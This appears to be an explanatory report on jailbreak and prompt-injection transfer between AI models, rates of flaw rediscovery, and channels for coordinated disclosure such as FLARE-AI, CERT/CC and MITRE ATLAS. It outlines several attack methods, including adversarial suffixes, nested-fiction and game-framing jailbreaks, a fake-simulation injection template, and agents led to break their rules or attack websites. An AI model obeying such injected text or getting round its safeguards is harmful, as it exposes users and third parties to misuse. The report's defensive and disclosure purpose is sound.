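A transferable attack is made for one model but also works on others. Zou and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023 with GCG, a program that searches for a string of text that, when added to a forbidden request, makes a model answer it. The search needs access to a model's weights, so they ran it on two open models, Vicuna and Guanaco, and then tried the strings on commercial models. According to *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026), the attacks succeeded more than 85% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude-1. An attacker could therefore develop an attack on an open model and use it against a company's model without access to that model's weights.

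Two public competitions have since tested agents on a much larger scale. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long contest in which almost 2,000 people tried about 1.8 million times to make agents break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models from eight developers. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly. Indirect prompt injections succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The organisers then reran 4,700 of the successful attacks on 19 models. These attacks also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o4-mini, which had not been in the contest. A single template, with only the harmful task changed, produced violations in 45% to 58% of the tested behaviours on three Google models, and in 33% on one Cohere model and one Meta model.

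The second competition covered only indirect prompt injection, and an attack usually had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 participants against 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To measure how often attacks transfer between models, they reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. Because each of these attacks had already worked on at least one model, success rates were much higher: 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5, 16% on Gemini 3 Pro, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL.

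The results depended heavily on which model an attack had first beaten.

| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | – | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

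An attack that beats a resistant model will usually beat a weaker one, but the reverse is rarely true. The company with the most resistant model is therefore likely to learn of the attacks that its rivals most need to hear about. After the competition, the organisers gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full set only to government institutes in the UK and the US. Under that arrangement, OpenAI would not receive an attack that participants had used only on Claude.

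These percentages probably overstate the danger to real products. Participants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack, and they could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for the next. Only 44 attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 went into the transfer test. Many attacks also failed when the organisers repeated them on the same model.

A well-known attack can also stop working. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), a generic attack from a public benchmark failed every time against most of the six target models and succeeded 3.6% of the time against another. But a language model trained to write new attacks against one target also broke frontier models it had not trained on. A warning that gives only the wording of one attack may therefore be of little use to a rival, which needs to know the method behind it.

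### Why some models fail alike

Models from the same developer tend to have the same weaknesses. In the 2025 competition, attacks transferred readily between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

*Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) offers an explanation for why jailbreaks transfer between models, based on 20 open-weight models from three families. The researchers gave each model 10,000 ordinary prompts and compared the models' internal representations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They checked whether prompts that lay close together in one model also lay close together in another. They then measured how well a jailbreak's results on one model predicted its success on the other. The predictions were better for pairs of models with more similar representations. No pair with high similarity had low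 transfer, although some strong jailbreaks also worked on both models in dissimilar pairs.

Some attacks also work across developers. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked with minimal changes in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. It presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, and one participant submitted all 63 versions of it. The researchers suspect a weakness in something the major models share, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. That is plausible, but developers keep most of their training data and methods secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether two models fail in the same way because of similar data, similar methods or descent from the same earlier model.

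A model's general ability is only weakly related to how well it resists attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Across the models in the 2026 competition, the correlation between test scores and attack success was −0.31, which could easily have been chance. How the developer trains the model seems to matter more.

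*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) also found that transfer depends on a model's family and safety training as well as its size. Among open models, the largest resisted most attacks developed on the others. But attacks developed on a single open model worked at high rates on closed frontier models without adaptation. Although the Qwen3 VL attacks failed on Claude, they were a different kind of attack, and a model that resists one kind may not resist the other. *ContextualJailbreak* used simulated conversations to obtain forbidden answers, while the competition used instructions hidden in outside data.

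### Rediscovery in ordinary software

Transfer studies show whether an attack would work on a rival's product, but not when the rival would learn of the flaw. For ordinary software, two studies in 2017 estimated how often a second party finds a known flaw. Both were relevant to the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), through which the government decides whether to report a flaw or keep it for spying and law enforcement. Keeping a flaw secret is more dangerous if someone else is likely to find it.

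*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Ablon for the research organisation RAND, examined 207 flaws that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016, along with the exploits it had built for them. RAND used the group as a stand-in for a government agency. It divided the 14 years into equal intervals, measured the share of the group's secret flaws that had become public by the end of each one, and removed those flaws before the next count. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, the share was 40%.

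*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates. The researchers collected 2,679 mostly severe flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted those that at least two parties had reported independently. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 3.5% for OpenSSL to 21.9% for Android. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report.

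| | Ablon (RAND) | Herr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws studied | 207, from one private group | 2,679, from four public projects |
| What counts as rediscovery | Someone else finds the flaw and it becomes public | A second party reports the flaw to its maker |
| Rate within about three months | 0.87% | 9.5% (Chrome), 20.2% (Android) |
| Rate within a year | 5.7% | About 10% (Chrome), 21.9% (Android) |

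Much of the gap comes from the choice of flaws. RAND's private group collected flaws that it could use in attacks, and these may have been harder to find than average. Chrome and Android attract many researchers, who earn rewards for reporting whatever they find. The ease of finding a flaw does seem to affect how often others find it too. Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that it received duplicate reports for 16.9% of its most severe flaws and 28.1% of those one severity level lower.

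Both studies also missed some rediscoveries. RAND could count a flaw only after it became public, so it would not have known if a foreign spy agency had found the same flaw and kept it secret. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the dataset was small and perhaps unusual, and that critics of government secrecy were asking a slightly different question. Herr and colleagues could generally count duplicates only until a flaw became public, because few people report a flaw that is already known. Record-keeping was also a problem. OpenSSL's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders, and the first version of Herr and colleagues' study counted duplicates filed by Google's automated testing system. Removing such errors lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

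For AI products that anyone can test, the higher estimates are probably the better guide. But both studies looked for the same flaw in the same code, so neither measured how long one browser maker took to find a flaw that a rival had already found in a different browser.

### Whether AI makes rediscovery faster

If many people use similar AI models to search the same code, they should often find the same flaws. Experiments give this some support. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested whether three models could find six flaws linked to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Each model had 18 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times and found three of the six flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded once, and Kimi K2 never did. These results are from May, and stronger models have come out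 since.

Two months later, *HoF-Bench* (2026) found that other models could rediscover most of a set of real flaws that an AI system had found, though no single run found most of them. Repeating the search helped, and dividing the same number of runs among different models helped more, because the flaws they missed only partly overlapped. The benchmark gave the models the files containing the flaws, which made the task much easier than searching an entire program.

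Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 new CVE records between January and October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The number of people and organisations credited with finding flaws rose from 3,987 to 10,326. With more people searching, more of them should find the same flaws, and there are signs that this is happening. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the embargo ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

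Software makers have not sped up their fixes to match. In a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to software makers, the median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days every year from 2016 to 2026. If rediscovery is getting faster, someone else is now more likely to find a secret flaw before the fix is ready.

Early access to Mythos Preview provides some indirect evidence that different parties find the same flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares 13 large US firms that received the model through Anthropic's Project Glasswing with Chinese firms that could not. The US firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms'. Outside researchers who had previously worked only on the US firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' code. The firms may have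 been finding flaws that these researchers would otherwise have found, but the researchers may also have moved because they expected to earn less there. Mosk counted disclosures and did not measure how often two parties found the same flaw.

AI has probably made rediscovery in ordinary software faster, but nobody has published a new rate to compare with those of 2017.

### No comparable rate for AI products

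For flaws in AI products, there is no recurrence rate, not even an old one. The closest measurement covers flaws that recur within a single product. In *X.js*, Afonso, Pereira and colleagues (2026) looked for four classes of flaw in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. They counted a recurrence when a package that had already fixed one flaw received a new advisory for another of the same class. Recurrences made up at most 10% of each year's advisories until 2024, 14% in 2025 and 45% in the first seven months of 2026. One AI agent, OpenClaw, accounted for 50 of the 125 recurrences in 2026, but the share was still 34% without it.

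When a class of flaw recurred in AI agents and tools, it typically did so 11 days after the previous advisory for that class, compared with 2.8 years in other libraries. The developers may be writing insecure code quickly, or more people may be examining these products. Fixing one flaw often left others of the same class in the same product, even though its developers knew about the class.

To calculate a rediscovery rate across rival products, researchers would need a list of every product that had a given flaw, including those whose developers had not noticed it. For each product, they would also need to know when the developer learned of the flaw, whether it found the flaw itself or was told about it, and when it made the fix. Advisories rarely contain all of this, and some flaws never get one. Companies record more in their private bug trackers but seldom share them. Herr and colleagues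 approached more than a dozen software makers and projects, but could not get such records from Apple, Microsoft or Cisco.

Researchers would also have to agree on what counts as the same flaw. *HoF-Bench* gives credit only for finding the exact flaw, not for finding another flaw of the same class or in the same file. Prompt injection has no faulty line of code to compare, so someone would have to judge whether two differently worded attacks exploit the same weakness.

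### What a late warning costs: an illustration

Without such data, one can still work out how much a warning might save. The numbers that follow are invented for illustration.

Suppose five developers each sell a product with the same flaw. Working alone, each would find it after six months on average, at random and independently of the others. With five developers searching, the first discovery takes 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 months on average. Four developers are then left, so the second takes another 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5 months, and the last three take a further 2, 3 and 6 months. The last developer therefore finds the flaw after 13.7 months on average. If a product-month is one month that one product spends with a flaw its developer doesn't know about, the total is 5 × 6 = 30 product-months on average.

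Now suppose the first finder warns the other four after *d* months. The five products accumulate 5 × 1.2 = 6 product-months before the first discovery. The other four add 24 × (1 − e^(−*d*/6)) while they wait for the warning, a figure that allows for the chance that some of them find the flaw before it arrives.

| When the first finder warns the others | Total product-months of ignorance |
|---|---|
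| At once | 6 |
| After two weeks | About 8 |
| After one month | About 10 |
| After three months | About 15 |
| After six months | About 21 |
| Never | 30 |

A warning after two weeks saves about 22 product-months. If the first finder waits three months, close to the 90 days researchers commonly give a software maker to prepare a fix, the saving falls to about 15.

Developers also need time to fix a flaw once they know about it. If each takes 100 days, roughly the Zero Day Initiative's median, the five products remain vulnerable for another 16 product-months, with or without a warning. That brings the total to about 46 product-months without a warning and 24 with one after two weeks. The warning still saves 22 product-months, but it now cuts the total by about half instead of three-quarters.

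Some developers may also ignore the warning. If two of the four do nothing until they find the flaw themselves, the warning prevents 11 product-months of ignorance instead of 22. Lbath and colleagues found that outside maintainers had fixed 5% to 26% of the flaws reported by programmes that sent reports in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those reported by programmes that selected their reports carefully. The programmes differed in other ways too, but a carefully checked warning probably has a better chance of getting a response.

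A warning can also leak. Suppose that attackers would need a year on average to find the flaw alone and that each fix takes 100 days, and count only the time during which attackers know of the flaw and a product is still unfixed. Without a warning, attackers get about 17 product-months. A warning after two weeks reduces this to between 4 and 5 if it stays secret. If it reaches attackers on the day it goes out, they get about 17 again, so the warning doesn't help. If attackers would have needed two years on average, they would have had only about 10 product-months without a warning, so a leaked warning does more harm than good.

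The developers' discoveries may not be independent either. If all five use the same scanner, they may find the flaw on the same day, in which case a warning saves nothing. Faster searching also reduces the benefit of a warning. If AI tools cut each developer's average time to find the flaw from six months to one, the total without a warning is only 5 product-months, and a warning after two weeks reduces it to about 2.5. The two-week delay is then longer than the roughly six days the first finder needed to discover the flaw.

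Some recurring flaws have no complete fix. In the 2026 competition, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, even for the most resistant models. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker succeeds about once in every 200 attempts. An early warning about prompt injection lets a developer limit the damage months sooner, but some attacks will still get through.

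## Reporting one flaw to several developers

An early warning saves time only if someone sends it to every company with the flaw, and the person who found the flaw usually has to do this. Suppose an independent researcher discovers a jailbreak that works on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and several smaller companies' chatbots. The researcher has to find out where each company takes reports, whether it wants reports about jailbreaks, and whether it might ban or sue someone for testing its product.

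### Where to send the report

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 prominent systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Some belong to developers and cover only their own products. Others include systems run by security bodies, public databases of AI failures, and 0DIN, Mozilla's reward programme for AI flaws. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a reporting framework that some governments use internally, but it has no public form yet.

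| Where the report goes | Products covered | Fields (required) | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Its own | 9–20 (5) | Yes | Yes |
| Google's AI reward programme | Its own | 10–12 (8–9) | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Its own | 7 (4) | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for harmful content | Its own | 12–15 (6–9) | No | No |
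| CERT/CC | Any | 23–29 (13) | Yes | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 28–45 (18–20) | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 53 (15) | No | Yes |
| 0DIN (Mozilla) | Any | 10 (9) | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Any | 13–19 (6) | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | 19 (7) | Yes | No |
| AIAAIC Repository | Any | 10 (9) | No | No |
| OECD framework | Any | 29 (7) | No | Yes |

A short form is quicker to fill in, but it can leave out what a developer needs to reproduce the problem. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it on Anthropic's website, through a programming interface or inside products such as Cursor. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has published the flaw or is about to. The people who handle reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information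 to decide which reports to deal with first.

Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels, and fewer still had heard of CERT/CC, CISA or MITRE. Some post their jailbreaks on social media instead. Even a researcher who knows all the channels has to repeat a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms.

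The last column of the table shows that eight of the 12 systems have some process for sharing reports with others, such as affected companies or governments. But Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers forward reports to their rivals, even when the rivals' models could plausibly have the same flaw. If the researcher tells only OpenAI, OpenAI will probably not pass the report on.

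### What companies accept

A company may also turn the report away. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* covers vendors' policies up to August 2025. The researchers found no disclosure channel, not even an email address for security reports, at 96 of the 264 vendors (36%). Only 48 vendors (18%) mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies. Few of those named specific kinds of flaw, so the acceptance rates are based on small numbers.

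| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |

Three of the 264 vendors expressly invited reports of jailbreaks. Most of the others did not say whether they accepted such reports, though some may in practice. Cursor's policy, for example, did not mention AI vulnerabilities, but the company had fixed a flaw that let an attacker run code through prompt injection. Eight vendors, including OpenAI, Cohere and GitHub, sent people reporting AI problems to a separate form or address and offered no reward for those reports.

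Whether a developer accepts a report can depend as much on how the researcher describes the flaw as on the flaw itself. A prompt injection that exposes another customer's files is also unauthorised access to data, and every policy that mentioned such access accepted reports of it. A jailbreak is harder to describe as unauthorised access because usually only the person who typed it sees the result.

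Out-of-scope rules hinder warnings about recurring flaws more than reports about a single product. If the first company closes the report as out of scope, its engineers may never find the cause, so they have nothing useful to tell anyone else. The researcher has earned nothing and has less reason to report the flaw to other companies. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are also the flaws most likely to work on models built by different companies, while a flaw in one company's access controls may exist nowhere else. Companies are therefore most willing to accept reports of some of the flaws that their rivals are least likely to share.

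The flaw may also be in a model made by a company the researcher has never dealt with. Many applications run on another developer's model, which the application's maker can't repair. Among model providers, 48% had policies that addressed AI vulnerabilities, compared with 17% of other vendors. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends that application makers either forward reports to the model's developer or say publicly whose model they use.

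### Why companies keep the scope narrow

The vendors' most common reasons for these exclusions were that a problem had no demonstrable effect on security (eight vendors) or that the model was behaving as expected (seven). Five, including Meta, excluded problems that nobody could reproduce consistently. Only two said that they couldn't patch the behaviour. One was OpenAI, which wrote in its policy that problems with models "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly". Google said that fully preventing jailbreaks might be infeasible and that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session.

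These are reasonable grounds for not rewarding every jailbreak, since a company pays rewards for information it can act on, and one more wording of a known trick may not qualify. They are weaker grounds for refusing to accept reports at all, since a developer and its rivals can still restrict their models' tools or watch for attempts to exploit a weakness they can't remove.

The volume of reports is a more practical concern. Stanley (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, described a "seemingly unending deluge" of reports from people using language models to search open-source software for flaws. Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, reported that machine-generated noise was overloading security teams and reward programmes. Both wrote about ordinary software, but the problem could be worse for jailbreaks, since anyone can reword one and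 submit it again. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that near-identical reports could flood a shared system, and suggested using software that recognises reports with the same meaning.

Some developers have opened separate programmes instead of widening their main one. Google has one for abuse risks, and Anthropic has a reward programme for model safety open only to invited researchers. An invitation-only programme limits the number of reports, but it doesn't help an outsider who has found a jailbreak that works on six products.

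Others have proposed taking the decision about what counts as a flaw away from the company. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed a disclosure process for AI whose scope can expand, with an independent panel to settle disputes. Participants at the DEF CON security conference tried such a process in 2024. They received a description of what a model was meant to do, submitted statistical evidence that it did something else, and could take disagreements to a panel. The trial showed that the process can work at a conference, where the organisers set the rules and everyone agreed to them.

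### Permission to test

To learn which companies' products have the flaw, the researcher has to test them, which may break the companies' terms of use. A research safe harbour removes some of that risk. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, 67% of the policies that mentioned AI contained a safe-harbour clause, compared with 18% of the others. Only about one in five of all vendors, including those with no policy, offered a safe harbour.

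Even a good clause covers only the company that wrote it. Someone who wants to test a jailbreak on products from six companies needs a promise from each, and a cautious researcher may skip the companies that have not made one, which makes those companies less likely to learn that they have the flaw. Vague wording can also discourage testing. One policy prohibited any action that "could potentially harm our LLM systems", which leaves researchers to guess what the company would consider harmful.

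Some outside evaluators now treat a safe harbour as a condition for early notice. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluator, says in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (last updated August 2026) that it may give no advance warning to a developer that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or that has repeatedly retaliated against researchers. A developer that reserves the right to sue researchers may therefore learn of a flaw only when it is made public.

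### FLARE-AI: one form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI so that researchers would not have to repeat the same report for each developer. Between June and August 2025 they consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. People who report flaws wanted a short form, while those who receive reports wanted more detail. As a compromise, the form has six required fields and up to 30 in total, and it shows only the questions that apply to the case.

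The form begins with three yes-or-no questions. One is whether the report involves child sexual abuse material. If it does, the system refuses the submission and directs the reporter to the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence can be a crime. The other two are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which of four types the report falls into: a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. A jailbreak that nobody has yet misused would be a vulnerability.

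The researcher then selects the affected models and describes the flaw, and FLARE-AI turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. FLARE-AI suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw, including developers, coordinators such as CERT/CC, and public databases. The researcher decides which of them get the report. FLARE-AI can also convert the file into formats some recipients already use. By default it keeps no copy, so a researcher can download the report and send it by hand.

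FLARE-AI went online as a working demonstration on 1 July 2026. Zhu and colleagues write that it then delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to take them. One of its connections is to VINCE, CERT/CC's case-handling system, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. MITRE, Hugging Face, the AI Incident Database, the OECD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also worked with the team on the design, and several of the collaborators have committed to connecting their systems. A rival developer can get an automatic warning only if it has connected its own system.

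There is no evidence yet that FLARE-AI speeds up fixes. Security researchers tried prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the team used their comments to remove confusing terms and add missing options. Longpre and colleagues leave the effect on reporting rates and coordination to future research. They also acknowledge that people could abuse the system, which can send a bad report to a dozen companies at once.

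### The coordinator and the embargo date

After a form delivers a report, someone still has to check it, look for other affected companies and agree on a publication date with all of them. CERT/CC's *CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes disclosure as repeatedly asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one". A coordinator works out whom else to tell so that the researcher, who may have tested only one or two products, doesn't have to.

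Carnegie Mellon set up an AI security response team in 2023, and CERT/CC has worked with it since (Campus Technology, *Carnegie Mellon Software Engineering Institute Forms AI Security Incident Response Team*, 2023). When a FLARE-AI report reaches VINCE, specialists from both groups review it. If they think it warrants action, they arrange disclosure with the affected developers and with companies that have built the model into their products. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team, told Carnegie Mellon University that people who report flaws do not usually check whether other vendors have the same weakness. The coordinator can check this and publish a notice for all the affected vendors.

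Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) proposes a new centre, solely for AI, that would send each flaw report to everyone able to help, including developers and data providers. A specialised centre might know the field better than a general coordinator. But it would start without companies' trust, and researchers already have trouble finding existing reporting channels.

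A case becomes hard to track once a dozen companies are involved. In 2022 the Software Engineering Institute, the part of Carnegie Mellon that runs CERT/CC, published Vultron, a formal model of disclosure among many parties. It represents a case as a set of defined states and the permitted moves between them. Company A may have finished its fix while B is still checking whether the report is genuine and C has not opened it. If they all describe their progress in the same terms, the coordinator can see who is holding up publication, and software can do some of the tracking.

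No disclosure model can make the companies work at the same speed. Suppose A needs 10 days to fix the flaw, B needs 40 and C needs 120. If everyone waits for C, the flaw has four months to leak. If the coordinator publishes on day 60, C's users spend the next 60 days exposed to a flaw that anyone can read about. A and B can protect their own users before publication if they run their products on their own servers and can change them without revealing why. But if B's product is open source, anyone who reads the code can see the fix, including people looking for a way to attack C.

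A fixed limit stops the slowest company from delaying publication indefinitely. Transluce generally publishes a flaw in a publicly available system no more than 60 days after telling the affected developers. It will agree to a longer delay only if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the flaw. C would need an extension, and might get one by switching off the vulnerable feature while it worked on a fix.

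The use of AI to find flaws is a reason to shorten embargoes, since other people with similar tools may soon find the same flaws. In the discussion that followed Stanley's message, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat flaws found with a language model as already public. Lang (2026), an engineer at the software company Red Hat, supported him. The rule suits a jailbreak that a model produced on request, but it would be a poor rule for one that took a specialist weeks to devise.

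Many jailbreaks may work again once someone rewords them, so it is unclear when an embargo should end. The embargo gives each company time to make the known attack harder, and the coordinator has to decide how much improvement is enough to end it.

### When several developers got the same warning

CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), published in January, described a jailbreak in a single product. That spring, CERT/CC handled two jailbreaks that each worked on several companies' chatbots with almost the same wording. David Kuzsmar reported one, called Inception, which asked the model to imagine one fictional scenario inside another. Jacob Liddle reported the other, which asked the model how it should not answer a question and then moved between ordinary and forbidden requests.

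CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services as vulnerable to the Inception jailbreak: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. All but Meta AI were also vulnerable to Liddle's method. CERT/CC published the note on 25 April, but some companies had had more time to prepare than others.

| Company | Date CERT/CC notified it | Days before publication |
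|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI | 6 March 2025 | 50 |
| Meta | 18 March 2025 | 38 |
| X (Grok) | 8 April 2025 | 17 |

The note names Copilot as affected, but the list of notified vendors has no entry for Microsoft. CERT/CC may have missed a vendor, a risk it warns other coordinators about.

The warning reached rival developers before publication, and some apparently acted on it, but outsiders can't tell which ones or how well their changes worked. According to the note, various vendors responded and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but it contains a statement from only one company, DeepSeek. DeepSeek called the report a traditional jailbreak and not an "architectural-level vulnerability", and it is listed as unaffected by Inception. According to the entries for the other six companies, CERT/CC had received no statement from them.

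*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes an earlier, less successful attempt, in which Boucher and colleagues told several companies that a single invisible character could disrupt their commercial language-processing models. The researchers received little response, and most of the companies did not fix the problem at the time.

A more recent case seems to have gone better. In mid-2026, the security company LayerX described a way to make AI web browsers ignore their safeguards by convincing the model that it was playing a game. The browser could then try to hack a website. The affected products included OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet. LayerX said the companies had fixed the flaw, according to *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026). Developers may respond more readily to attacks that make a product do something harmful than to attacks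 that only make it produce forbidden text, though three cases are too few to establish that.

In all three cases, someone outside the competing companies gave the warning. Some developers also share information privately through the Frontier Model Forum, but an outside researcher can't count on a report reaching other developers that way.

Under its policy, Transluce may report a security vulnerability to other developers, as well as the one whose product it tested, if it believes the vulnerability could transfer to their systems. It counts universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, as security vulnerabilities. It decides case by case whether to give developers advance notice of other problems with a model's behaviour, such as manipulation or flattery, partly because developers may be unable to fix them quickly and users may benefit from knowing at once.

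Developers sometimes give evaluators special access to a system under a non-disclosure agreement, and Transluce acknowledges that such an agreement may prevent it from following its own policy. An evaluator with this access may therefore find a flaw that also affects the developer's competitors and be legally unable to tell them.

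## What MITRE ATLAS and the OWASP lists record

A developer that hasn't been warned about a flaw can still read about it in a public catalogue. The two best-known catalogues for AI are MITRE ATLAS, which describes what attackers do, and the OWASP lists, which rank kinds of risk. Neither is a register of individual vulnerabilities, so engineers have to work out from a general description whether a particular product has the flaw.

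### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, launched ATLAS in 2020 with Microsoft and other contributors. It modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems.

ATLAS has four main kinds of entry. A *tactic* is something an attacker wants to achieve, such as getting data out of a system. A *technique* is a way of achieving it, such as making an AI agent email the data to the attacker. Some techniques have narrower sub-techniques. *Mitigations* are defences, and *case studies* describe particular attacks or demonstrations.

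| | September 2025 | November 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactics | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Techniques, including sub-techniques | 112 | 140 | 170 |
| Mitigations | 26 | 32 | 35 |
| Case studies | 33 | 42 | 57 |

The first column comes from MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025), the second from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, and the third from EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff.

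In its July 2026 data, MITRE ATLAS (2026) lists each technique with a number, a description, the kinds of AI system it applies to, and the dates MITRE created and last changed the entry. Each technique also has a maturity level. "Feasible" means that it has worked in research, "Demonstrated" means that someone has shown it on a realistic system, and "Realized", the level assigned to jailbreaking, means that attackers have used it.

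Anyone can propose an ATLAS entry, but much of the recent growth came from Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID) runs with its member companies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) credits the project with more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. ATLAS now comes out monthly.

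Some of the techniques, including "Publish Hallucinated Entities", came from case studies (CTID, 2024). Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name. According to a companion entry in ATLAS, different models have invented the same names, so an attack prepared with one company's model may also reach users of another's.

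Cunningham and Dotter thank 16 companies for contributing. Most are banks, security firms and other businesses that use AI or protect people who do. Microsoft is the only one with a widely used chatbot, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are not on the list. Their engineers can read ATLAS, but the companies most likely to learn of a new chatbot flaw did not help write this part of it.

### MITRE's incident-sharing scheme

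MITRE also collects private reports of AI incidents. When it launched this scheme in October 2024, it invited reports from anyone and planned to give trusted contributors anonymised data about incidents elsewhere. According to Longpre and colleagues, the scheme has no route to public disclosure.

Outsiders therefore can't tell how many reports MITRE has received, who has seen them, or whether any has led a rival to fix its product. MITRE has published its first "Rapid Response Report", which Cunningham and Dotter describe as a faster way to analyse new incidents, but they do not link it to any report from the scheme.

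The scheme is also meant for incidents, and Rehberger found most of the image leaks before anyone is known to have exploited them. A developer that relied on incident reports would have heard about them too late or not at all.

### The OWASP lists

The OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open community of security specialists and developers, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list first appeared in 2023, and new editions followed for 2025 and 2026. The current edition came out in August 2026, and OWASP (2026) counted more than 10,000 downloads in the first 48 hours.

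An OWASP entry is closer to a short chapter than to a database record. The 2025 entries describe a risk, give common examples, recommend defences, sketch a few attacks and list further reading. The 2026 edition kept the same ten headings but renamed one and reordered eight, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

| Heading in 2026 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
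| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Text that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Confidential data reaching people who should not have it |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | A model with more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | Compromised models, data or software from outside |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 | Tampering with training data or with the model |
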